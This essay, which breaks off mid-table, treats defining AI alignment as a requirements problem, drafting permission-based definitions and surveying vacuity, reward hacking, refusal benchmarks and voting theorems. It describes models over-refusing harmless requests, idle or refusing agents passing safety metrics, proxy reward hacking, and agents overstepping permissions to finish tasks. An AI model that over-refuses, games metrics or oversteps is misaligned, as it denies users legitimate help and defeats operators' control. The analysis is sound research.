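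> An agent is aligned on a set of tasks if at most 0.1% of its runs on those tasks include an action outside the permissions that its operator wrote before the run. An action is a single operation that reads, changes, runs or sends something outside the model's own text, whether the agent performs it directly or through a program or another agent that it started. A permission is a written line that names an operation, what the agent may perform it on, and any condition. An action is outside the permissions if no line covers it.

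The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. Only the last clause of the definition has changed. Version 2 keeps the word "runs" because the right fix depends on how testers will sample runs.

An operator's list might begin like this:

- The agent may edit files in the billing folder.
- The agent may run the tests in the billing folder.
- The agent may restart the test server between 18:00 and 06:00.
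- The agent may send messages to the person who set the task.

The third line has a condition, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as a measurable attribute indicating the circumstances in which a requirement applies. Here the condition is that it is after 18:00, which can be checked with a clock. "The agent may restart the test server if necessary" would leave the decision to the agent, and one such phrase in a list of permissions could excuse almost any action. INCOSE lists "if necessary" among the escape clauses that writers should avoid.

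Suppose one of the billing tests downloads a data file from the internet. The agent has permission to run the test, so under version 1 people could argue about whether it had overstepped. Under version 2 the run fails, because a program that the agent started contacted an outside server and no line covers that. This is harsh on an agent that had no reason to expect the download, but an honest mistake counts as a failure here, and the operator can add a line to cover it.

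The drawback is a longer list. An ordinary test may read hundreds of library files and write temporary ones, and the operator has to cover those with lines such as "The agent may read files in the installed libraries folder". Drawing the boundary at the agent's own commands would save this work, but then the list would not restrict anything the agent did through a script.

An agent's private reasoning isn't an action under this definition, so an agent that considers breaking out of its environment and decides against it has stayed in scope. A reply to the user is an action because it sends something, but the definition doesn't require the reply to be true.

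### Where the criteria fit badly

Completeness is the hardest criterion to carry over. A single requirement is complete if it gives readers the information they need to understand it, and a definition of alignment should do the same. INCOSE's criterion for a set of requirements is far more demanding, since the set must describe the system's necessary functions, safety, security and much else without relying on other sets. A partial definition is not meant to meet this second criterion. The scope definition, for example, doesn't cover whether an agent's code works or whether the agent flatters its user. Adding "and behaves well in other respects" would make the definition look more complete, but nobody could apply the new clause.

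The criterion "appropriate" can mislead too. Engineers usually specify the result and leave the design open, but in alignment the method can matter as much as the result. As noted earlier, training a model's written reasoning to look unobjectionable may teach the model to hide its intent. A definition could reasonably forbid that kind of training even when the outputs look fine, and INCOSE allows a requirement to constrain the design if there is a rationale.

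A deeper mismatch comes from how engineers divide a requirement among components. Katz and colleagues describe dividing a limit on a system's total weight into smaller limits for each part. Developers can't divide "oversteps in at most 0.1% of runs" this way among the layers of a neural network, because nobody specified what each layer should do. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as "a learned specification derived from data". The system may therefore behave incorrectly even when the code is correct.

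*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from the software researchers Zave and Jackson that helps locate the problem:

D, S ⊨ R

R is what people want to be true once the machine is in use, S is what the machine must do, and D is what they assume about its surroundings. The formula means that if D and S hold, R must hold. Suppose a company wants no customer data to leave its network (R) and requires its agent to send messages only to internal addresses (S). This works only if internal addresses don't forward messages outside (D). If one does, data can leak even though the agent meets S.

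With a learned system, D also includes assumptions about the training data, and these are usually implicit. For example, an agent might have learned to obey permissions written as English sentences and then work for an operator who keeps them in a spreadsheet.

One response is to write requirements for the training data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this remains an open challenge. It proposes deriving data requirements from a model of what causes what, and demonstrates this on an industrial prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The approach seems promising where engineers already understand the causes, as they do with an overheating motor, but it's hard to see who could model all the reasons an agent with a command line might overstep. The paper also notes that people can test robustness to a change of context only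 if someone has defined the expected context, which is a good reason to state the range of situations.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, cites a systematic review by Villamizar and colleagues. They confirmed that conventional ways of gathering, specifying and validating requirements transfer poorly to machine learning, and that the specialised replacements remain weakly evaluated.

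It also describes a newer practice, evaluation-led development, in which the requirement is an executable test with reference data, a scoring guide and a passing threshold. This makes the requirement verifiable from the start, but it also makes the goal passing the test, which is only a proxy for the intended behavior, so a model that had merely learned to pass would meet the requirement by definition. The scope definition can safely use part of this idea by having operators write permissions that a program can check against a log, while still applying to every run, not just those in the test.

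### Whether the criteria prevent defects

Researchers have proposed many rules for writing requirements, with little evidence that following them helps. In *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, Frattini (2024) reports 206 quality factors, which are features such as sentence length that supposedly make a requirement better or worse. Most are based on someone's view of good practice.

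*Requirements Quality Research* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 57 publications on requirements quality factors to see whether they linked those factors to effects later in development. Seventeen reported no effect on later work. Of the other 40, 19 only hypothesised the effect, 10 cited another publication for it, and 11 derived it inductively. Nine of the 57 mentioned costs, but none measured them. The sample came from a single earlier review, so the exact proportions may not hold for the whole field. But that review covered empirical work, where evidence should be easiest to find.

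Frattini and colleagues want researchers to judge a requirement by its effect on the people and programs that use it. By this standard, the same feature can be both good and bad. For example, leaving user interface details out of a requirement makes it harder to understand but easier to maintain, because those details change often.

More recent papers make the same complaint. *Adopting Use Case Descriptions for Requirements Specification* (2025) finds that researchers still concentrate on proposing new defects, and that most of the evidence comes from laboratory settings. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) notes that some supposed defects turned out to help with some activities. *Description and Comparative Analysis of QuRE* (2025), which presents a set of Mercedes-Benz requirements labelled for weak words, acknowledges that quality judgements depend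 heavily on context and are partly subjective.

The rule against the passive voice, which "written" breaks, has better evidence than most. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) compares the studies. In the original experiment, Femmer and colleagues gave 15 university students seven requirements each, all in the active voice for one group and all in the passive for the other. The students turned each requirement into a domain model, a diagram of the people and things involved and the links between them. Those with passive sentences missed more links (p = 0.001). The experiment found no significant difference in how many actors the students missed, although textbooks object to the passive because it hides who acts.

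*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) calls that experiment one of the few controlled experiments on requirements quality that its authors knew of. It reanalyses the data with a Bayesian model, which estimates how likely each outcome is, and allows for differences between participants and between requirements. The passive voice led to more missing links in about 34% of cases, fewer in 17%, and the same number in 48%.

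*Applying bayesian data analysis for causal inference about requirements quality* (2025) reports a new experiment with 25 participants, mostly from industry, and four requirements. In this experiment, the figures were 45%, 25% and 30%. A conventional test on the new data gave p = 0.025, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the threshold of 0.01 that the experimenters had set because they were testing five outcomes at once.

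The conclusion also depends on the statistical assumptions. When Frattini and colleagues broke the first reanalysis into steps, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.17 to 0.82 under one set of assumptions and from 0.03 to 0.92 under another. Only the second interval excludes zero. The passive voice probably does some harm, but less than the original p-value suggests.

None of these studies tests whether requirements that meet all nine criteria lead to fewer defects. The criteria still help find faults, as the example of "written" shows, but meeting them is not much reason to trust a definition. Frattini and colleagues' approach suggests a more direct test of the scope definition. People will use the definition to mark runs as passes or failures, so its author can give several of them the same logs and check whether they agree. Lubos and colleagues had at least four people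 with software engineering backgrounds rate each requirement, and treated it as flawed on any criterion where the raters reached no majority.

With a tolerance of 0.1%, a small disagreement between markers can change whether an agent counts as aligned. The tolerance allows 10 failures in 10,000 runs. If two markers disagree about 50 of those runs, or 0.5%, one could count 5 failures and the other 55, so only the first would call the agent aligned.

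## Ruling out definitions that are met trivially

Version 2 of the scope definition counts an agent that does nothing as aligned, because the agent never takes an action outside its permissions and so oversteps in 0% of runs. This fault remains even if everyone marks the logs the same way, and clearer wording won't fix it. A definition is vacuous if systems can meet it for reasons unrelated to what its author cares about.

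"The system acts in line with somebody's values" excludes almost nothing, since somebody approves of nearly anything. Only a useless system could meet the definition "the system never contributes to any harm", because any system that people use for real work will eventually contribute to some. A definition can also be met trivially if it depends on a condition that never arises. For example, an agent meets the definition "the agent stops whenever its operator tells it to" if its operator never gives the order.

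### Vacuity in model checking

Engineers who verify hardware and software have a way to detect conditions that never arise. In model checking, a program explores every possible behaviour of a model of the system and reports whether a formula holds. A standard example is the requirement that the system eventually grants every request, which might come from computers sharing a printer:

AG(request → AF grant)

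AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". If no computer ever sends a request, the formula is true, but the engineer has learned nothing about how the system handles requests.

In 1997, Beer and colleagues described a method for detecting such passes, which worked for a limited class of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised it in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. The idea is to change part of the formula and see whether the verdict can change:

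1. Check the original formula, and suppose that the system passes.
2. Replace "grant" with "false", a statement that never holds. The formula now requires something impossible to follow every request, so it can be true only if there are no requests.
3. Check the new formula. If the system still passes, "grant" made no difference to the verdict, and the original pass was vacuous.
4. If the system now fails, look at the run that made it fail. That run contains a request, and because the system met the original formula, a grant follows. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an interesting witness.

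In general, a pass is vacuous in some part of the formula if replacing that part with anything else would not change the verdict. Here we only need to try "false", because nothing is harder to satisfy.

The test can give odd results. Suppose the printer issues a grant every second whether or not anyone has asked. Every request gets its grant, but the pass counts as vacuous in "request" because replacing "request" with "true" doesn't change the outcome. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) lists such debatable verdicts among the replacement test's weaknesses. The result can also depend on irrelevant changes to the model, or on which logical operators the language includes. A vacuous pass is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

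Someone defining alignment often has no system to check yet. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the same situation in model checking and notes that it isn't clear how to define vacuity without a system. But an author can make some progress by imagining a few systems. In version 2, the permission list is the natural part to replace. An idle agent passes under both the operator's real list and a blank one, so its passing is no evidence of whether it respects permissions. An agent that repairs billing code might pass under the real list but would fail under the blank one.

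The opposite replacement shows that an operator can also make the definition trivial to meet by permitting too much. Version 2 requires each line to name an operation, and "The agent may run any program on any computer" meets that requirement. A few lines that broad would let every agent pass.

### Unhackable proxies

It can take a proof to show that a reasonable-sounding definition has only trivial examples. Suppose a developer trains a system on a proxy and wants a guarantee that improving the proxy score can never make the system worse at what matters. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this guarantee for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by earning rewards.

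A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the proxy and J₂ its value under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

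A proxy reward function and the true reward function are unhackable if no move from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

A pair of reward functions can meet this definition for two uninteresting reasons. One reward may be trivial, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same value, so no change of policy can raise it. Or the two rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically, so the proxy is as good as the true reward.

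Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is really worth 1 point, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. Three policies then have these values:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 2 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

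The proxy does not distinguish between the top two policies, but it never reverses the true order. On this set, the pair is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent.

Now add a policy that chooses at random, cleaning the whole house on 75% of days and only the kitchen on the other 25%:

proxy = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

true reward = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5

If training moves the robot from this policy to cleaning the attic and bedroom every day, the proxy rises from 1.5 to 2 while the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2, so this one random policy is enough to make the pair hackable.

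Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random. They prove that in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

The reason is geometric. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each situation, and its value is the sum of each count multiplied by the corresponding reward. We can therefore picture policies as points whose coordinates are their visit counts, and each reward function as a slope across that space. If two slopes point in different directions, some direction goes up one and down the other. When the policies fill a region of the space, training can take a small step in that direction.

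A developer cannot avoid this by considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the whole house on 99% of days and only the kitchen on the remaining 1%. Its proxy score is 1.98, just short of the maximum of 2, and its true reward is 2.98. Switching to cleaning only the attic and bedroom would raise its proxy score by 0.02 and lower its true reward by 0.98.

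Restricting the policies to a finite list does help. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function on such a list forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that isn't constant rises steadily in one direction, so two such rewards must agree about every pair of policies or disagree about every pair. However, a finite list poorly describes a neural network in training, which changes its probabilities in many tiny steps.

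Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, which makes the theorem less alarming. The existence of a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing proxy hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes won't find that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. One fix they suggest is to count a reversal only if the true reward differs by more than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly allows small errors for systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, after finding the strict requirement too hard to meet.

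Other impossibility theorems show that no system can meet a target. This kind is easier to overlook because a few systems still pass. An author whose definition requires that something never happen, across every behaviour a system could have, should check that some non-trivial system meets it. The scope definition is less demanding because it allows some tolerance and covers only a named set of tasks, but an agent that does nothing still meets it. If a developer used "share of runs without an overstep" as a training reward, an agent could earn the maximum by doing nothing.

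### Raising harmlessness scores by refusing

Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice, so it gets a perfect score on any test that uses only harmful requests. Real models don't refuse everything, but they do refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. According to the paper, strengthening a model's training against toxic requests may also make it reject more harmless requests like this one.

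Researchers measure this over-refusal with benchmarks of safe but suspicious-looking requests. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 of them, including a harder subset of 1,000, along with 600 toxic requests to catch models that simply agree to everything. More recently, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated new requests of both kinds and tested 24 models. Some of their results were:

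| Model | Handled harmful requests safely | Answered benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude-4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would choose Claude-3.5, which refused nearly a third of the benign requests. Deniz and colleagues report a strong link between safety and over-refusal, although Phi-4 did worse than Claude-4.5 on both measures. They selected requests on which models tend to disagree, so these figures overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

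The same benchmark's hallucination measure also rewards refusals to answer. It counts them as "non-hallucinated", so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 100%. Deniz and colleagues considered a stricter measure that penalises such replies.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing benign requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 models with publicly available weights. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B fits the expected tradeoff, refusing 11.12% of benign requests and complying unsafely with 0.30% of toxic ones. But Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign requests and still complied unsafely with 11.70% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

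The two studies used different models and requests, and neither correlation establishes what happens when a developer makes a particular model more cautious. A comparison across models also reflects how well each model tells the two kinds of request apart. A weak model can do badly on both measures and a strong one well on both, which would hide a tradeoff that each developer still faces.

Comparisons between training methods, or between successive models from one developer, are more informative here. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that models trained with a method called R2D refused harmful requests at a high rate, but often refused substantially more benign ones too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity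 tests of its coding tool, but also over-refused more. The increase in benign refusals can be small in absolute terms. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, reports a score of 99.78% on requests that break the rules, while refusals of benign requests rose from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23%.

Developers can improve one score without lowering the other. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped rewarding refusal in training and instead penalised unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewarded help, including indirect help such as suggesting a safe alternative. It reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than o3 on ambiguous requests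 and substantially more helpful. These are the companies' own evaluations, but they suggest that a model can be safe without refusing heavily.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it knowingly kept filters that would block some harmless cybersecurity work, because it wanted a wider safety margin. A definition shouldn't classify that choice as a mistake, but it should still show that harmless work was blocked.

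Combining the error rates on harmful and benign requests into one score doesn't always rule out a model that refuses everything. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* uses the F1 score, which falls when a model refuses benign requests and when it complies with harmful ones. A model that refused everything would still score 0.67 out of 1 on a test with equal numbers of each, but it would fail if the two rates had separate thresholds.

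### Adding a usefulness clause

An author can check whether a definition is met trivially by finding one system that passes it and does work somebody wants, and another that fails it and that somebody might build. A program that deletes files at random doesn't count as the second example, because it isn't something somebody might build. If the author can't find the first example, the definition may admit only useless systems, and if they can't find the second, it may exclude nothing. They should also test systems that do as little as possible, because a definition can have good examples of both kinds and still admit an agent that does nothing.

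The obvious repair for the scope definition is to require a minimum rate of completed tasks and specify what counts as completed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, a test of how agents handle customer requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the test counted an empty response as success on these. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, while a real agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

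Counting every response that isn't a refusal as an answer would also be too generous. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies emotionally worded requests, notes that a model may acknowledge a user's feelings without refusing or answering. Before the paper's intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave substantive answers to only 98 of 128 harmless requests.

Version 3 therefore has a second condition, with a check that idleness can't pass:

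> An agent is aligned on a set of tasks if it completes the task in at least 80% of its runs and acts outside its operator's permissions in at most 0.1% of them. Before each run, the operator writes the permissions and a check that the result must pass for the task to count as complete. The check must be one that an agent doing nothing would fail.

The definitions of "action" and "permission" are unchanged from version 2. If the permissions make a task impossible, the check can require the agent to tell the person who set the task which permission is missing. An idle agent fails this check because it sends no message.

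Suppose that 5% of the tasks really are impossible. Four imaginary agents might then produce these results in 10,000 runs:

| Agent | Runs with an overstep | Tasks completed | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Always says it lacks permission | 0 | 500 | Passes | Fails |
| Works carefully | 6 | 8,600 | Passes | Passes |
| Finishes at any cost | 300 | 9,500 | Fails | Fails |

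An author needs only two examples, the careful agent and the one that finishes no matter what. The second agent oversteps in 3% of runs, which is plausible given that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded much higher rates in its simulated attacks.

The 80% minimum is as arbitrary as the 0.1% tolerance, but it has to be higher than any lazy strategy could score. If 85% of the tasks were impossible, the agent that always says it lacks permission would pass. Whether anyone would want an agent that scores 80% is a question of competitiveness. The new condition doesn't rule out overly generous permissions. To do that, the operator has to name a plausible action that the list excludes.

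Someone who shares Christiano's view could object that an agent that tries hard and fails is incompetent, not misaligned. That seems right, and the new condition mixes incompetence with misalignment. It also breaks the rule that a requirement should cover only one thing. An operator can reduce these problems by reporting the two rates separately and treating an agent that fails only on completion as unproven instead of misaligned. Similarly, engineers conclude from a vacuous pass that the check was uninformative, not that the system is broken.

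Training agents on the completion rate also creates a new risk, because an agent can sometimes finish more tasks by overstepping its permissions. This was part of one agent's reasoning in the Hugging Face attack. The tasks should therefore include some that the agent could finish only by breaking its permissions.

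## Targets that no system can meet

Version 3 of the scope definition excludes idle agents, but a definition can also be so strict that no system can meet it. Its target may contradict itself, the available evidence may not be enough to identify the target, or meeting it may take more resources than anyone has. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts theorems about AI by mechanism, and three of its categories (tradeoffs, indistinguishability and intractability) roughly match these problems. Rice's theorem concerns whether anyone can tell that a system meets a target, which is a separate question.

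Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some impossibility theorems are very specific or depend on implicit assumptions. It helps to read such a theorem as a list of assumptions that can't all be true, because someone defining alignment can then look for one to drop.

### People who disagree

Suppose the agent that maintains a company's billing software takes instructions from three people, and the definition requires it to do what the majority prefers. On Friday evening the agent finds a fault. It can repair the fault at once, phone the developer on call, or wait until Monday.

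| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Repair | Phone | Wait |
| Ben | Phone | Wait | Repair |
| Carol | Wait | Repair | Phone |

Ann and Carol (the developer on call) prefer repairing to phoning, Ann and Ben prefer phoning to waiting, and Ben and Carol prefer waiting to repairing. Whatever the agent does, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no agent can meet the target.

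Other voting rules avoid this particular problem but have others. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He set four conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent group ranking for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they place other options.
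- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. One proof uses the same circle. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking follows them whenever they all agree about a pair of options. By the second condition, everyone together is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split in two. Suppose everyone in one part has Ann's ranking, everyone in the other part has Ben's, and everyone outside the set has Carol's.

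The Anns and Bens all prefer phoning to waiting, so the group ranking must put phoning above waiting. If it also puts repairing above waiting, the Anns have prevailed alone, because only they prefer that. If it doesn't, then waiting is at least level with repairing, so phoning is above repairing. Only the Bens prefer that, so they have prevailed alone. The second and third conditions imply that whichever part prevails alone on one pair can do so on every pair, so that part is a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

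A definition can drop any of the four conditions. It can drop the requirement to handle every combination of rankings if the options lie along a line, such as spending limits, and each person prefers limits closer to their own ideal, because majority preferences then can't form a cycle. It can drop the third condition by asking how strongly people feel, if their answers are comparable. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is not very worried about Arrow's theorem because he thinks an AI system may not have to treat different people's preferences as incomparable. A definition can also accept a dictator, as companies often do when a manager's decision overrides a subordinate's.

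### Ranking whole populations

Eckersley worries more about theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. These theorems apply even when we can measure everyone's welfare on one scale. He presents several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and the simplest has four conditions. The numbers below are invented, and a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living.

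| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at welfare 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, plus 1 billion people at 1 |
| 3 | 1.001 billion people at 2 |
| 4 | 1.001 billion people at 3 |

World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because making people happier and adding others whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. World 3 is at least as good as World 2 if we care enough about inequality. The condition requires this only when enough people are badly off, and we can suppose that a billion is enough. World 4 is better than World 3, because it has the same number of people and everyone is happier. The last condition is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If World 1 is that high-welfare population, it is at least as good as World 4. Together, these comparisons imply that World 4 is better than itself.

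Eckersley drops the assumption that the ranking must be complete. He would let a system treat some pairs of outcomes as uncertain, and he proves that at least two comparisons must be uncertain. Suppose only the comparison between World 1 and World 4 is uncertain. The other three comparisons still imply that World 4 is better, which contradicts that uncertainty.

Training a system on human choices doesn't avoid the theorem if the system still learns a complete ranking. Eckersley considers accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

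His alternative doesn't settle what an agent should do when it reaches an open comparison. The agent could do nothing, ask a person, or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that no option is ideal. Doing nothing at every open comparison would also bring back the idle agent. Few definitions have to deal with these problems, though. A list of permissions for maintaining billing software doesn't rank populations, but a system that allocates a hospital's resources may do so implicitly.

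### Reward models that override unanimous preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

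Pr[a person prefers x to y] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

where r is the reward, and chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

Learning a reward function from human feedback combines the preferences of many people, so Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge it as a voting rule, using two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank x above y if every voter prefers x to y. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a permitted reward function can produce it.

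The permitted reward functions are linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear rule fails both axioms if it minimises a total penalty for disagreeing with voters and the penalty function meets some mild conditions, chiefly convexity. Bradley–Terry meets these conditions. The proof starts with three candidates and two groups of voters with opposite rankings, derives the rewards that minimise the penalty, and then adds candidates to produce the violations.

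In an invented example, all voters slightly like courtesy, giving it a weight of 0.1. Detail has a weight of 1 for 80% of them and −1 for the other 20%. Every voter compares every pair of replies.

| Reply | Detail | Courtesy | Score from the 80% | Score from the 20% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.13 |

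Every voter prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C first, so the rule fails Pareto optimality. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, because 80% of voters share the ranking A, B, D, C, which a linear reward can produce.

Under Bradley–Terry, an 80–20 split implies a fixed gap in reward, about 1.39, however much the two replies differ. Replies A and B each beat C by 80 to 20, although A is five times as detailed as B. A weight on detail large enough to explain B's lead would predict a much larger lead for A. Since A is the only reply with much courtesy, the best fit reduces its lead by giving courtesy a negative weight of −0.13, which makes D lose to C because D is polite.

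One remedy is to drop linearity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that if the developer can give each reply any reward, the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks replies by the Borda count. A reply earns a point from each voter for every reply that the voter places below it. In the example, D averages 1.4 points and C 0.4, which restores the unanimous order. The Borda count still violates pairwise majority consistency in other cases, and Ge and colleagues consider it arguably impractical for RLHF, where the reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared. Near-copies of a reply can also change the learned reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers this weakness especially natural for language models, which often generate many versions of the same answer.

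The other remedy keeps linearity and changes the rule. Ge and colleagues construct a linear rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that developers could implement with fewer violations, but leaves open how to run it efficiently with many candidates.

The theorem shows that "the system maximises a reward fitted to people's choices" is a poor statement of a target, because someone who wants the system to respect unanimous preferences has to state that separately. It guarantees only that some set of preferences will cause a reward model to override a unanimous preference, so it doesn't show how often real reward models do this.

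### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

The theorems so far assume that we know what each person prefers. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. Applying the definition requires some way to find out what the operator wants, and an obvious way is to watch what the operator does.

Suppose Ann always chooses coffee over tea. Perhaps coffee has a reward of 1 for her and tea 0, and she picks whatever has the highest reward. But perhaps coffee has a reward of −1 and tea 0, and she picks whatever has the lowest. She ends up with coffee either way. In general, the action that maximises R is the action that minimises −R:

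argmax R(a) = argmin −R(a)

Maximizing total reward R over a lifetime of decisions is the same as minimizing total reward −R. A perfectly rational agent with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R therefore behave identically in every situation, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. A system that mistook a rational person for an anti-rational one would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

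Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), make this precise by splitting an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns a reward into behaviour. Observation can reveal at most the complete behaviour π, and many pairs satisfy

p(R) = π

One such pair has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that produces π regardless of what the reward is, like a person acting purely from habit.

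Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does little to rule out strange ones such as the anti-rational explanation. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The rational and anti-rational explanations have almost the same length, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner.

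The habit explanation does even better, because it is about as short as an explanation can be. It consists of the shortest program for the behaviour plus a reward of zero. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also generate the behaviour, with a few extra lines to run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The true explanation of a human being is probably longer, because it has to specify her values, all her biases, and which is which. Preferring simplicity may therefore favour a wrong answer.

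Nobody thinks people are anti-rational, so we can assume that they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann think we need this kind of assumption about what people value and how they reason, and that it can't come from observation alone. But ruling out anti-rationality doesn't settle ordinary cases. If a man keeps smoking after saying he wants to quit, we can't tell from his behaviour whether the smoking is a mistake or the statement was insincere.

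A definition should not assume that behaviour alone determines the target. The scope definition uses written permissions instead. An agent still has to assume that the operator means roughly what the words ordinarily mean, but this assumption is much weaker than a theory of all her biases.

### The cost of agreement

Even if the target is consistent and people can state it, everyone involved may need a very long conversation to agree on how it applies. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how long that conversation would need to be.

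His model has N agents, which include both people and AI systems, and M tasks. Each task has an objective f, such as honesty or privacy, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state that the task could be in. The agents start with different information and different beliefs about which state is the true one. They exchange messages until, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

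Here Eᵢ[fⱼ] is agent i's expected value of the objective, given what it knows at that point. Any two agents' estimates must be within ε of each other, except with a probability below δ. This ε is the permitted difference between estimates, whereas the ε in the scope definition is a failure rate.

The number of states, D, can be enormous. Each yes/no feature of a task, such as whether the server is live or whether it is a weekday, doubles the number of possible states, so 30 features give 2³⁰ states, or 1,073,741,824.

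Nayebi proves lower and upper bounds on the communication the agents need to agree. In the hardest cases, they can't agree with less communication than the lower bound. A particular method always succeeds within the upper bound. The examples use M = 2, N = 2, ε = δ = 0.1 and 30 features, and ignore constant factors.

| Bound | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
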